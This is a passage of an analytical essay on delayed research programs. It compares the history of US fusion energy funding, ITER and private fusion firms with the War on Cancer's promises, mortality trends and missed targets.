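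People often describe the Act as a $20 billion, 20-year program. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, uses that phrase, but the enacted text contains no such sum. It authorized money only for fiscal 1981 and left the rest to later Congresses. (Stephen Dean chaired the committee that prepared the 1976 plan and later ran Fusion Power Associates, a group that promotes fusion, so he is a well-informed witness but not a neutral one.)

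Ronald Reagan took office three months after the Act became law, and later Congresses did not provide the money. According to GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), the program received $451 million of the $493 million the Act envisioned for fiscal 1982, and $466 million of the $616 million it envisioned for 1983. That $466 million was worth a little over $300 million in 1978 dollars, less than half of what Logic III required that year.

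The Department of Energy (DOE), which had absorbed ERDA in 1977, responded by dropping both the engineering device and the demonstration plant. It instead planned a single intermediate-size test reactor, which it also did not build.

The next attempt came in 1990, when an advisory panel recommended a demonstration plant by 2025 and a budget that would grow from $318 million that year to $620 million in 1996. The panel also assumed that DOE would build a compact tokamak to reach ignition in the early 1990s. According to Dean, DOE got neither the tokamak nor the money. DOE then planned a different machine, the Tokamak Physics Experiment. The fiscal 1995 budget request, quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), described it as the next major American tokamak, but DOE canceled it too.

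Congress made the deepest cuts soon afterward, reducing the fusion budget from $365 million in fiscal 1995 to $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997, a fall of 38 percent in two years. Even before these cuts, the 1995 budget was only about a sixth of the Logic III figure for that year, after adjusting for inflation. Congress also ordered DOE to shut down TFTR, Princeton's record-setting tokamak, and to leave the ITER collaboration.

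Along with the cuts, Congress told DOE to stop running fusion as a program with a schedule and to concentrate on the underlying science. DOE's advisers then described a restructured program with no target date for a demonstration plant. In 1999, a White House budget examiner, Michael Holland, told a fusion meeting that his office saw fusion "as a science program and not an energy technology program". The people who set the budget for American fusion no longer treated it as mission research. Calling the program late after 1996 is a little odd, because its sponsor had withdrawn the date.

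In the early 1980s the oil shortage eased, and the new administration was cutting many kinds of programs to try to balance the federal budget. Much of the cutting to fusion therefore had little to do with the physics, which supports the underfunding explanation. If sponsors had cut fusion only after bad experimental results, the low budgets would mainly have reflected how hard the problem was.

### What the budget graph can prove

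Dean plots the funding in the 1976 plan against actual spending. The Logic III line climbs past $1 billion a year, while actual spending peaks early and then declines. Fusion researchers have used graphs like this for years to answer the joke that fusion is always 30 years away.

The graph shows that the condition attached to the 1998 date was never met, so it is unfair to accuse the planners of promising a reactor by 1998 and failing to deliver it. After the early 1980s, the program resembled Logic I more than any other path.

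However, the graph can't prove that the reactor would have worked on time if the money had come. Its two lines show spending, and the dates attached to them were forecasts that the planners thought depended on experimental results as well as budgets. For Logic III, they worked out several cases for the tokamak. The demonstration reactor would start in 1995 with good results and in 2005 with poor ones. In a further case, the results were bad enough that DOE would have to reassess the whole approach, and the planners gave no date for a reactor. The good and poor cases were therefore ten years apart on the same budget. Moving from Logic III to Logic V, which roughly doubled yearly spending, brought the date forward by eight years.

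The planners also had little data from reactor-like conditions. Typical ion temperatures in 1976 were 0.5 to 1.5 keV, while a reactor needed about 10 keV, and no tokamak had yet burned deuterium-tritium fuel. The surprising confinement results of the early 1980s, first bad and then good, had not yet come. The plan listed 21 areas in which a demonstration reactor needed tests, including tritium handling and materials, and most of those tests were years away.

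In 1979, GAO's auditors pointed out that parts of fusion research were still basic research, and concluded that it was "premature to assume" that anyone had identified all the problems ahead. They asked the Secretary of Energy to describe fusion in budget documents as a long-term option with unknown potential. DOE agreed that it was long-term but wanted any such description to mention the high potential payoff. In the 1980 Act, Congress found that money was the limit. But it also told the Secretary to speed up research in areas where "lack of knowledge" was holding fusion back, so it apparently did not think that money was the only thing missing.

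One part of the plan got a fairly direct test. According to GAO, the planners expected to demonstrate scientific feasibility in 1981 under Logics II, III, IV and V. DOE used the term to mean getting more energy out of fusion than was spent creating the fusion conditions. The date was the same for all four because it depended on TFTR, which the government had already agreed to build. TFTR produced its first plasma in December 1982 and its first deuterium-tritium shots in December 1993. Its gain never exceeded about 0.3, and no magnetic machine has yet reached 1.

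Budget limits account for some of that delay. DOE and laboratory officials told GAO that limited funds had helped delay TFTR's completion from June 1980 to March 1982. But budget limits can't easily explain the low gain, because Princeton eventually built the machine and ran it on the right fuel. Dean writes that TFTR and its European and Japanese counterparts all reached conditions "approximating" breakeven, a generous description even of JET's gain of 0.63. If a forecast about the next machine was this far off, the forecasts for the three generations after it deserve little confidence, whatever the budget.

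The dates had also been slipping while budgets rose. In 1970 federal officials told Congress that they would prove the scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980, and in 1973 they expected breakeven in the late 1970s. By 1979 they expected it in the mid-1980s. From 1973 to 1979, annual spending on magnetic and laser fusion together grew from about $75 million to about $500 million. Large machines take years to build, so some delay between spending and results is normal. But the extra money was not bringing breakeven closer nearly as fast as officials had expected.

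Slow progress can also cause low budgets. In the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's table *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, spending on magnetic fusion rises from $1.1 million in 1953 to $29.2 million in 1958, then falls to $25.5 million by 1963. That decline followed the discovery that magnetic fields held plasma far worse than theory predicted. More recently, DOE officials told GAO that they spend little on commercializing fusion largely because the technology is immature. Slow progress fits the early 1960s much better as an explanation than the early 1980s, when tokamaks were improving quickly and the budget fell behind anyway.

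A graph of American budgets also leaves out other countries' programs. ERDA estimated in 1976 that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort, measured in working years. Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union kept building tokamaks through the 1980s, and none of them produced a demonstration reactor either. This is only modest evidence against the underfunding explanation, because none of them ran a program on the scale of Logic III. But because their work continued, an American cut could not have stopped the field on its own.

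The evidence suggests that underfunding only partly explains why fusion was late. The United States did not pay for the machines that its own planners considered necessary, and without them it could not have had a demonstration reactor by 1998. The evidence that paying for them would have produced one by then is much weaker. My best reading of the plan's figures is that, even with the Logic III money, a reactor would have come some years after 2000, and only if the tokamak had proved suitable for a power plant.

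### Putting most of the money on the tokamak

A program can also be late because its managers backed the wrong machine. In 1979 the tokamak received about 65 percent of DOE's money for magnetic fusion. Another 15 percent went to the magnetic mirror, a straight tube with strong magnets at the ends that reflect escaping particles back into the middle. The rest went to eight other ideas.

The mirror could in principle run continuously, whereas tokamaks of the time worked in pulses, and the mirror's plasma tended to clear itself of impurities. Experts from the electric utilities told GAO that scaling up the tokamak required the most complex engineering of any approach, and they worried that it would make an uneconomic power plant. The mirror's main weakness was that plasma leaked out of its ends. ERDA put the energy gain of recent mirror reactor designs at only 1.0 to 1.1, and wanted two or three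 times as much.

In June 1978, two groups of advisers warned against concentrating fusion research too narrowly. One, set up by DOE, thought it "too risky at this stage" to emphasize a single concept, and also too risky to postpone the engineering until physicists finished their experiments. It wanted more basic research on more concepts. The other, set up by the White House science office, said that the competing magnetic and laser programs were each trying to skip the normal stages of developing a poorly understood technology.

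GAO's auditors accepted that work on more concepts would reduce the risk, but thought that spreading a limited budget would delay breakeven and make it less likely. Their concern was reasonable, because heat escapes quickly from a small plasma. A fusion experiment has to be large before researchers can use it to answer the most important questions, and two half-funded machines may both be too small. The tokamak was also far ahead of its rivals, and its later record suggests that DOE picked the best available approach for getting near breakeven.

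DOE officials knew that the tokamak was not necessarily the best approach for making electricity. They said in 1983 that they would bring the mirror to the same stage as the tokamak before choosing between them, but they did not have the money to do it. That year they requested more than $170 million for tokamaks and about $96 million for mirrors. Construction of the main mirror experiment at Livermore was behind schedule, and some fusion scientists told GAO that the mirror was at least three years behind the tokamak.

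The Livermore machine was the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, known after a redesign as MFTF-B. It was meant to reduce the leak by plugging each end of the main tube with a smaller mirror. The laboratory spent about $372 million and most of a decade building it, and dedicated the finished machine on February 21, 1986. DOE immediately shut it down to save money, before anyone had run an experiment on it.

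MFTF-B might well have fallen short of its design, as some doubted it would work and a smaller Livermore machine had already had trouble with its end plugs. But closing it at that point was a strange way to save money, because DOE had already paid for nearly all of the hardware and gave up the experimental results it was meant to produce. DOE should have either cancelled the project several years earlier, if the mirror was unpromising, or gone ahead with the tests in 1986, if they were still worth doing in 1985.

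Dean writes that as budgets fell during the 1980s, program managers tried to keep the tokamak program strong by cutting the other magnetic approaches. Many scientists objected that the tokamak was too complex and would be too expensive as a power plant. In the early 1990s they staged what Dean calls "a revolt, of sorts", which slowed the American tokamak program further and modestly revived other designs. This happened just before the cuts of 1996 and 1997, so the alternatives gained a larger share of a much smaller budget.

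This makes it hard to treat concentration and underfunding as rival explanations. The 1976 plan included several alternatives to the tokamak, with large experiments for the most promising and a choice among them later. The managers narrowed the program mostly because they could no longer afford that plan. With more money they might still have favored the tokamak, but they would also have run MFTF-B and found out whether its end plugs worked.

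The history of the tokamak and the stellarator is an argument for continuing research on alternative designs somewhere. Princeton could switch to the tokamak in 1969 only because Soviet physicists had spent years developing it while American laboratories had not. By 1979 the United States had no significant stellarator program, but German and Soviet researchers kept working on the design. In May 2025 the German stellarator Wendelstein 7-X held a plasma for 43 seconds at a triple product that matched or beat the best tokamak results for pulses of that length.

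So it matters a lot whether one looks at one country or at the world. American managers could concentrate on the tokamak without much harm to the field as long as other countries pursued different designs. But most of the large foreign programs also put the tokamak first. Several groups of experts may have independently reached the right conclusion, or they may all have been following the same early Soviet success.

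### ITER's two kinds of delay

ITER tests the underfunding explanation better than the American budget graph does, because its sponsors did eventually pay for it. The project grew out of the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. It is a tokamak designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a ratio (Q) of 10, but it will not generate electricity.

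ITER's first twenty years look like a case of underfunding. The partners spent the 1990s designing the reactor and did not start construction, for reasons that Dean calls mostly financial. The United States left in 1998 and returned in 2003, and the partners then argued over whether to build in France or Japan. They did not sign the agreement to build ITER until November 2006.

At that point, the seven members (the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) expected a first plasma in 2016 and a construction cost of about €5 billion. By 2010 they expected the first plasma in 2019. In 2016 the project moved it to 2025 and scheduled deuterium-tritium operation for 2035. By then the estimated cost had grown to around €20 billion. In July 2024 the project's managers announced another schedule and asked for about €5 billion more. They now plan to begin research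 operations in 2034, run the magnets at full energy in 2036, and start deuterium-tritium operation in 2039.

The 2024 change delayed deuterium-tritium operation, which matters more for fusion energy than the first plasma, by four years. Newspapers often reported a nine-year delay, from 2025 to 2034, but this exaggerates the change. The plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief, low-powered test of an incomplete machine, followed by years of installing more parts. The new plan skips this test and starts with a more complete machine.

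Some of the causes of ITER's delay were physical. Its plasma will sit inside a steel vacuum vessel made of nine sectors, each weighing about 440 tonnes. When the first sectors arrived, their edges differed too much from the design to be welded as planned. Inspectors then found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which protect the very cold magnets from heat. Chlorine left over from manufacturing had corroded the pipes. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator halted part of the assembly, partly over questions about radiation shielding. Workers had to lift out a sector they had already installed, and the repairs took years. The first repaired module went back into the assembly pit in April 2025.

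More money might have paid for better inspections or spare parts, but the engineers in 2006 still could not have known where the defects would appear. ITER is the first machine of its kind, and some faults show up only during assembly. NIF was also fully funded and about ten years late, though mainly because of inaccurate simulations rather than faulty parts.

ITER's organization caused further delay. The members contribute mostly by supplying components, and each wanted its own industries to learn how to make them. Manufacturers in different countries therefore made parts of the same systems, such as the vacuum vessel, and the central team had limited authority over them. An outside management review in 2013 was severely critical. The reliance on supplied components also means that no one knows ITER's full cost, because a component made in India or China has no agreed price in euros.

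ITER is limited evidence of how money affects fusion's progress, partly because its funding has not always been steady. For fiscal 2008, Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million requested for the American contribution. A single project with seven owners is also a very poor way to spend a large budget quickly, so one national program with the same money might have finished sooner. But the members have repeatedly agreed to pay more since 2006, and the date for deuterium-tritium operation has still moved from around 2020 to 2039. A shortage of money explains much of the delay before 2006 but rather little of the delay since then.

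### Private money

Private fusion companies have different incentives. Most of them can go bankrupt, and they can choose their own suppliers and abandon a design without approval from seven governments. The Fusion Industry Association, their trade group, counted nearly $10 billion of investment in fusion companies up to July 2025, most of it since 2021.

Private investment is still too small to test what money can do. The Logic III total would be between $55 billion and $75 billion today, depending on the price index, and investors have supplied less than a fifth of that, spread over some 50 companies. Governments have not made up the difference. In April 2026, Axios' *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts* (2026) reported that a DOE agency for advanced energy projects would commit $135 million to fusion over 18 months. This was the agency's largest fusion investment ever, but President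 Trump was seeking cuts elsewhere in the federal fusion budget.

The best-funded company is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018 and had raised nearly $3 billion by August 2025. It is building SPARC, a compact tokamak that should produce more fusion energy than its plasma receives in heating. The company first planned to finish SPARC in 2025 and now expects to start it in 2027. A two-year slip is small for the first machine of a new type, and much smaller than ITER's delays. But SPARC has not yet run, and many of the surprises at NIF and TFTR came after the machines were switched on.

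Helion has missed a more ambitious date. In 2021 it raised $500 million, with another $1.7 billion promised if it met certain milestones, and said its next prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Polaris began operating around the end of that year and had not produced net electricity by April 2026. Helion had the money it said it needed for this step, so a lack of funding is a poor explanation for the miss.

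TAE Technologies, a California company founded in 1998, has an even longer record. In January 2019 its chief executive, Michl Binderbauer, said that it would bring a reactor to market within five years. TAE had no reactor to sell in 2024. In December 2025 it announced a merger with Trump Media & Technology Group and a plan for first power in 2031. TAE has raised more than $1.3 billion, and its preferred fuel, hydrogen and boron, needs much higher temperatures than deuterium and tritium. (Companies that need investors also have an obvious reason to announce early dates, so their forecasts are probably more optimistic than what their engineers believe.)

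These three companies are weak evidence about what a full crash program could do, because none has had the money for one, but they are better evidence about individual steps. When investors funded a prototype due in a given year, it usually arrived at least a year late, and the result it was supposed to produce took even longer.

SPARC also depends on magnet technology that no budget could have bought in 1976. The fusion power a tokamak can produce per cubic meter of plasma rises with roughly the fourth power of its magnetic field, if the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same. Doubling the field therefore allows about 16 times the power from the same volume, or the same power from a much smaller machine. SPARC's field at the center of the plasma will be about 12 tesla, compared with 5.3 for ITER.

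Its magnets can reach this field because they use high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance in much stronger fields than the materials in ITER's magnets can. Physicists at IBM's Zurich laboratory, who were not working on fusion, discovered this class of materials in 1986. Manufacturers then needed more than twenty years to learn to make the materials into long, reliable tape.

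ERDA's planners had budgeted only for the older kind of superconducting magnet. Under Logic V, the demonstration reactor would have started up around 1990, four years after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in Zurich and long before anyone could wind a large magnet from the new material. Money made a large difference once the material was available as tape. Commonwealth Fusion Systems and MIT tested a full-size magnet at 20 tesla in September 2021, about three years after the company began.

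## What did the War on Cancer promise, and what did it deliver?

In 1976, fusion planners wrote down their target dates and the budget each one depended on. The best-known target date in cancer research, a cure by the American bicentennial in 1976, had no such plan, and histories disagree about who promised it. According to History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50* (2021), Nixon did so when he signed the National Cancer Act. KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* (2021) attributes the expectation only to "many people".

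Campaigners proposed 1976 as the target for conquering cancer before Congress took up the date in 1970 and before President Nixon had agreed to anything. On December 9, 1969, a full-page advertisement ran in The New York Times and The Washington Post under the headline "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." Mary Lasker, a wealthy philanthropist who had campaigned for medical research since the 1940s, paid for it through a committee she had founded. It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who believed that a cure was very close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into the moon landing. The quotation was followed by the question, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?"

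Nixon took up the comparison with the moon landing in his State of the Union address and when he signed the Act, but both times he left out the date. He did mention 1976 in the address, but in a passage about giving power back to state and local governments. In May, when he sent Congress his cancer bill, Nixon (1971) told Americans in *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* to put on "the armor of patience" for a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". In his spoken remarks at the December signing, which appear in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Nixon signing NCA*, he described a national commitment "to attempt to find a cure".

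History News Network is therefore probably wrong about the promise. Nixon still bears some responsibility for the expectation, because he compared the effort to the atomic bomb and the moon landing, which had each taken less than ten years, and listeners could infer a similar timeline for cancer. Some doctors encouraged it too. In February 1971 the cancer researcher John Burchenal told ABC News that the situation had never been "quite so ready to pop". Others were more careful. Michael Shimkin, who had studied smoking and lung cancer at NCI, said in a 1973 book that truly useful cancer drugs were still in the future. He called cancer "a solvable problem" but set no date, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Future's War on Cancer* (2011).

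The optimists could point to one real success. In the 1960s doctors had begun to cure some children with leukemia by giving them several drugs together. Lasker reasoned that if drugs could cure one cancer, they could cure others. James Holland, one of the doctors who had treated those children, joined her panel of experts but told her the field needed more basic science. "What we need is medicine for the people," she answered, as he recalled in a documentary by Retro Report, a nonprofit news organization.

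### What the National Cancer Act changed

Nixon originally planned to cut the cancer research budget, according to Retro Report. Then Lasker's friend Ann Landers urged readers of her advice column to contact their representatives, and about a quarter of a million did. Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible opponent in the 1972 election, was also sponsoring a cancer bill. Robin Wolfe Scheffler, a historian of science, told KFF Health News that Nixon embraced the war on cancer mainly to take the issue away from rivals like Kennedy.

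The argument in Washington was about how to organize cancer research, since nobody of importance opposed spending more on it. Lasker's allies wanted cancer to have its own agency, as space had NASA. *U.S. campaign to conquer cancer* (1971) reported that a new agency would probably absorb NCI, and that its supporters hoped to escape "bureaucratic restraints". Many scientists wanted to keep cancer research inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), close to the rest of biology. As a compromise, Nixon proposed a program inside NIH that had its own budget and answered directly to him.

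The Act largely followed this compromise. NCI stayed within NIH but gained a status that no other NIH institute had. The President would appoint its director. NCI would send its budget request directly to the President, so NIH officials could comment on the request but not reduce it first. The President would also appoint a three-member President's Cancer Panel to monitor the program and a 23-member board to advise on it, and both would report to him.

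The Act authorized about $1.6 billion over three years, which KFF Health News puts at almost $11 billion in 2021 dollars. Congress decides each year how much of the authorized money to provide, which is probably why accounts of the first year's budget differ. NCI's annual budget roughly tripled between 1971 and 1975, to about $690 million. The money paid for research, for training cancer specialists and for a national network of cancer centers. Nixon also turned the Army's biological warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, over to cancer research.

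### The criticism of 1975

The public grew impatient well before the bicentennial. In May 1975 Walter Cronkite reported on CBS News that the American Cancer Society was answering charges that the federal program was "wasteful and ineffective". In August NBC's Bob Jamieson reported that there was "little tangible to show for the money" and that some doctors and scientists considered the whole effort a costly error. The journalist Daniel Greenberg had argued earlier that year in the *Columbia Journalism Review* that reporters were repeating official optimism, although survival from the common cancers had barely improved since the 1950s. According to Scheffler, people began to call the war on cancer "a medical Vietnam".

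This was a fair judgment on the 1969 advertisement, but it came too early to be much of a judgment on the Act. Doctors usually report cancer survival over five years, and only three and a half had passed since the signing. A drug that entered its first trial in 1972 could not have produced five-year results by the summer of 1975, and would have taken even longer to affect national death rates. Sponsors who let the public expect a cure in five years had therefore left no time to show a result.

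### Incidence, survival and mortality

Three measures track a country's progress against cancer, and they can move in different directions. Incidence is the rate of new diagnoses. Survival is the share of patients alive some years after diagnosis, usually five. Mortality is the rate at which people in the whole population die of cancer.

Five-year relative survival for all cancers rose from 49 percent in the mid-1970s to 70 percent for people diagnosed from 2015 to 2021, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026*. Relative survival compares patients with similar people in the general population, which removes most deaths from other causes. Much of the gain is real, but survival can also rise without anyone living longer.

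Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms at 67 and kill him at 70. If his doctor diagnoses it at 67, he dies three years later and doesn't count as a five-year survivor. If a screening test finds it at 63 and treatment doesn't extend his life, he still dies at 70, but now he does count as one. Epidemiologists call the four years between the two diagnoses lead time.

Screening can also find tumors that would never have harmed anyone, which is called overdiagnosis. If 600 of 1,000 cancer patients die within five years, the five-year survival rate is 40 percent. If a new test then finds harmless tumors in 1,000 more people, the rate rises to 70 percent, although the same 600 people die.

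Something like this happened with prostate cancer. Doctors adopted a blood test for it around 1990, and diagnoses surged as the test picked up cancers in men without symptoms. Five-year survival rose from 68 percent in the mid-1970s to 97 percent in the mid-1990s. Prostate cancer deaths later fell 53 percent from their 1993 peak, so the test and better treatment probably saved lives, but nobody could have learned how many from the survival figures.

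Survival rates can also fail to reflect real progress. Cervical cancer survival was 69 percent in the mid-1970s and 68 percent in the latest figures, although the death rate fell throughout the period. Screening lets doctors remove abnormal tissue before it becomes cancer, and a woman who never gets cancer does not appear in the survival statistics. The cancers that remain may be the more aggressive ones. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the rise in pancreatic cancer survival, from 4 to 13 percent, to scans done for other reasons, which now find more tumors of a slower-growing type.

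Mortality largely avoids these problems, because an earlier diagnosis does not change the death rate unless it changes when people die. But it has to be adjusted for age, since cancer mostly kills older people. The United States recorded 4,981 more cancer deaths in 2023 than in 2022 because its population had grown and aged, but the age-adjusted death rate fell by 1.5 percent.

### The death rate since 1970

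The age-adjusted cancer death rate rose for twenty years after the Act and has fallen since. Siegel and colleagues give the 2023 figure, the latest available. The earlier figures come from the National Center for Health Statistics, which adjusts them to the same standard population.

| Year | Cancer deaths per 100,000 people, age-adjusted |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 198.6 |
| 1980 | 207.9 |
| 1991 (peak) | about 215 |
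| 2000 | 199.6 |
| 2010 | 172.8 |
| 2023 | 141.4 |

The cancer death rate in 2023 was 29 percent below the 1970 rate and 34 percent below the peak. After Nixon signed the Act, the rate took most of a generation to return to where it had been. It rose by an average of 0.5 percent a year from 1975 to 1991, then fell by an average of 1 percent a year until 2001 and 1.5 percent a year after that. Siegel and colleagues estimate that 4.8 million fewer Americans died of cancer through 2023 than if death rates had stayed at their peak.

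Over the same half century, the yearly number of cancer deaths nearly doubled, from about 331,000 to 613,000. Critics can therefore call the period a disaster by citing the count, while defenders can cite the rate and call it a success. The rate is a better measure of progress because the count also rises as the population ages.

### Was the country losing the war?

John Bailar, a biostatistician who had worked at NCI, made the most influential case against the program in *Progress against Cancer?*, which he and Elaine Smith published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 1986. They argued that the best single measure of progress was the age-adjusted death rate from all cancers combined, and found that it had risen by almost 9 percent between 1962 and 1982. By this measure, they wrote, "we are losing the war against cancer". They acknowledged progress against several less common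 cancers and in relieving patients' symptoms, but called 35 years of work aimed mainly at better treatment "a qualified failure" and wanted research to shift toward prevention.

Vincent DeVita, then the director of NCI, and other defenders of the program had two main replies. The first was that the 1982 death rate mostly reflected older medicine, because many patients who died that year had been diagnosed years earlier and new treatments take time to reach ordinary hospitals. The second was that a single rate for all cancers was misleading, because death rates were already falling among younger people while lung cancer, which doctors could rarely cure, was pushing up the total.

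In *The Fifty-Year Decline of Cancer in America* (2001), Brad Rodu and Philip Cole separated lung cancer from the rest and found that the death rate from all other cancers combined had fallen continuously from 1950 to 1998, by 25 percent in total. The overall rise that Bailar and Smith reported was therefore largely the result of smoking decades earlier. This weakens their charge that medicine was making no headway against cancer as a whole, but it strengthens their case for prevention, since preventing lung cancer was much more promising than treating it. The decline in other cancers also doesn't show that treatment was the cause. Deaths from stomach cancer, for example, had been falling since the 1930s, long before there were effective drugs.

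Bailar returned to the subject in 1997 with Heather Gornik, in *Cancer Undefeated*. They put the cancer death rate at 189.6 per 100,000 in 1970 and 200.9 in 1994, a rise of 6 percent. Their figures differ from those in the table because they adjusted to the 1990 population. They reported that the rate fell by 1 percent between 1991 and 1994. They attributed this decline mainly to less smoking and earlier detection, and called the effect of new treatments on mortality "largely disappointing".

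Richard Klausner, then NCI's director, and his colleague Barnett Kramer answered with an article subtitled *Defeatism versus the Reality of Progress*. They objected to pitting prevention against treatment, since much of the same basic research serves both.

The 1 percent decline was the start of a much longer one. Readers who concluded from Bailar's papers that cancer deaths would keep rising were wrong, and the first paper appeared only five years before the peak. DeVita's argument about timing has held up fairly well for breast cancer. In the 1970s, NCI paid for large trials of drugs given after breast surgery, and deaths from the disease began to fall after 1989, once the drugs were in wide use.

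Bailar was right to measure progress against cancer by mortality. The American Cancer Society now calls mortality the best measure, for much the same reasons he gave in 1986. He was also largely right about where the first big gains would come from.

### Prevention, screening and treatment

The best estimate of what lowered cancer deaths comes from Katrina Goddard of NCI and her colleagues, in *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (JAMA Oncology, 2024). For each of five cancers (lung, breast, colorectal, prostate and cervical), they used computer models to simulate a population's smoking, screening and treatment year by year. They estimated how many deaths an intervention had averted by comparing the deaths expected with and without it.

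| Cancer | Deaths averted, 1975–2020 | Share from prevention or screening | Share from treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 1.03 million | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 0.94 million | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 0.36 million | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 0.16 million | almost all | very little |
| All five | 5.94 million | 80% | 20% |

Prevention and screening account for 4.75 million of the 5.94 million averted deaths, and the decline in smoking alone accounts for more than half. Adult smoking fell from 42 percent in 1964, when the Surgeon General announced that cigarettes cause lung cancer, to 11 percent in 2023. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so the benefit came late. Men's lung cancer death rate peaked in 1990 and has since fallen by 62 percent. Women's smoking declined later, and their rate did not peak until 2002.

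On its own, the 80 percent figure can mislead readers about whether cancer medicine worked, because lung cancer makes up so much of the total. For the other four cancers together, treatment accounts for about 45 percent of the averted deaths.

The estimates depend on the models, because nobody can observe how much Americans would have smoked without the Surgeon General's report. A different guess would change the largest number in the table. The choice of baseline also explains why the estimate for five cancers exceeds the 4.8 million averted deaths that Siegel and colleagues count for all cancers. They assume that death rates would have stayed at their peak, whereas in Goddard's simulations people go on smoking and lung cancer deaths climb well beyond that peak.

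The study covers only the five cancers for which such models existed, and these cause about half of American cancer deaths. Most of them have a known cause or a good screening test. The study leaves out leukemia, lymphoma, testicular cancer and melanoma, where most of the success has come from treatment, so its 20 percent estimate for treatment is probably too low for cancer as a whole. It also stops in 2020, when newer drugs had been in use for only a few years. Siegel and colleagues cite a separate estimate that better survival at a given stage of disease prevented nearly 174,000 deaths between 2010 and 2019, and they think treatment's contribution has been growing.

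It is harder to say how much the War on Cancer contributed to the decline. Otis Brawley, then chief medical officer of the American Cancer Society, told Retro Report that the National Cancer Act may have contributed less than Terry's 1964 announcement. That seems right for the first two decades of the decline. Campaigners, taxes and smoking bans did much to reduce smoking, and researchers had the key evidence about cigarettes by the time Nixon took office. NCI deserves some credit for that evidence, since Shimkin and others produced part of it there in the 1950s, but their work predates the 1971 funding.

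### Where treatment succeeded

Treatment produced cures, mostly for cancers that kill relatively few people. In the early 1960s nearly all children with acute lymphoblastic leukemia, the most common childhood cancer, died within five years. About 90 percent now survive that long, and most of them are cured. Doctors improved survival by testing drug combinations in successive trials, adjusting doses, and treating the brain and spinal cord, where leukemia cells could persist. They had cured some children before the Act, but much of the improvement came later.

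These successes barely show in the national death rate. Fewer than 5,000 Americans under 20 get leukemia in a year, so even if doctors saved all of them, total cancer deaths would fall by less than 1 percent. The death rate understates the value of curing childhood leukemia because it counts the death of a four-year-old the same as the death of an 84-year-old. A measure of years of life saved would give these cures more weight.

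Outcomes for some adult cancers have improved almost as much. Five-year survival for chronic myeloid leukemia rose from 22 percent in the mid-1970s to 70 percent because of drugs that block the enzyme driving the disease. Most patients can now expect a nearly normal lifespan. Survival for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, rose from 32 to 62 percent after the mid-1990s. Deaths from melanoma were level for two decades, then fell by almost 6 percent a year from 2013 to 2017, when new drugs for advanced disease arrived. Melanoma diagnoses were still rising, so prevention can't explain the fall.

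Cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body remains much harder to treat. Across all types, five-year survival at that stage has doubled since the mid-1990s, from 17 to 35 percent. For lung cancer it has risen fivefold, but only from 2 to 10 percent.

Some celebrated treatments turned out to be useless or harmful. In the 1990s thousands of women with breast cancer had bone marrow transplants so that doctors could give them extremely high doses of chemotherapy. The treatment killed some of them. Fran Visco, who leads the National Breast Cancer Coalition, told Retro Report that it took more than ten years to find out that the transplants were no better than standard chemotherapy.

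In 1971, many people expected a single drug for all cancers, but none has appeared. Cancer is hundreds of diseases, and tumors can become resistant to drugs that work at first. Early in the program, researchers also hoped to find viruses behind most human cancers, but they did not.

### The later targets

Cancer institutions kept setting deadlines after 1976, but most of the later ones came with numerical targets, so it is possible to measure how far each fell short.

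| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| NCI, 1986: halve the death rate by 2000 | About 4 percent lower in 2000 than in 1980 |
| American Cancer Society, 1996: halve the death rate between 1990 and 2015 | 26 percent lower |
| American Cancer Society, 1998: cut incidence by 25 percent between 1992 and 2015 | Falling at about half the necessary pace by 2004 |
| Andrew von Eschenbach of NCI, 2003: eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015 | About 596,000 deaths in 2015 |
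| American Cancer Society, 2019: cut the death rate by 40 percent between 2015 and 2035 | About 11 percent lower by 2023 |
| Cancer Moonshot, 2022: halve the death rate within 25 years | Not yet due |

NCI's target for 2000 depended on large changes in behavior as well as better medicine. The plan relied most on reducing smoking, and it assumed that the share of adults who smoked would fall to 15 percent or less. About 23 percent still smoked in 2000. Even if smoking had fallen to 15 percent, the benefit could hardly have arrived within the plan's fourteen years, because former smokers keep a raised risk of lung cancer for many years.

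The American Cancer Society had a better idea of what was achievable, and it publicly reviewed its own result. In May 2016, a team led by Tim Byers of the University of Colorado reviewed the 1996 goal and found that mortality had fallen by 26 percent overall, 32 percent among men and 22 percent among women. The 2015 rate was not yet available, so the team estimated it by extending the 2010 to 2014 trend (American Cancer Society, 2016). Mortality fell most for lung, colorectal, breast and prostate cancer, which doctors already had ways to prevent, detect or treat.

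In the announcement, reprinted by Progressive Charlestown (2016), the reviewers wanted people to see the half-met goal as "a glass half full" and argued that the best goals stretch the limits of what renewed effort might achieve. This is a reasonable defense of a motivational target, but it is little evidence that the target motivated anything. The death rate was already falling when the Society chose the goal in 1996, and the starting year it chose was close to the peak. CancerNetwork's *ACS may miss its goal of decreasing ca incidence by 25%* reported on a review from about the midpoint that had already forecast that the mortality goal would be only half met.

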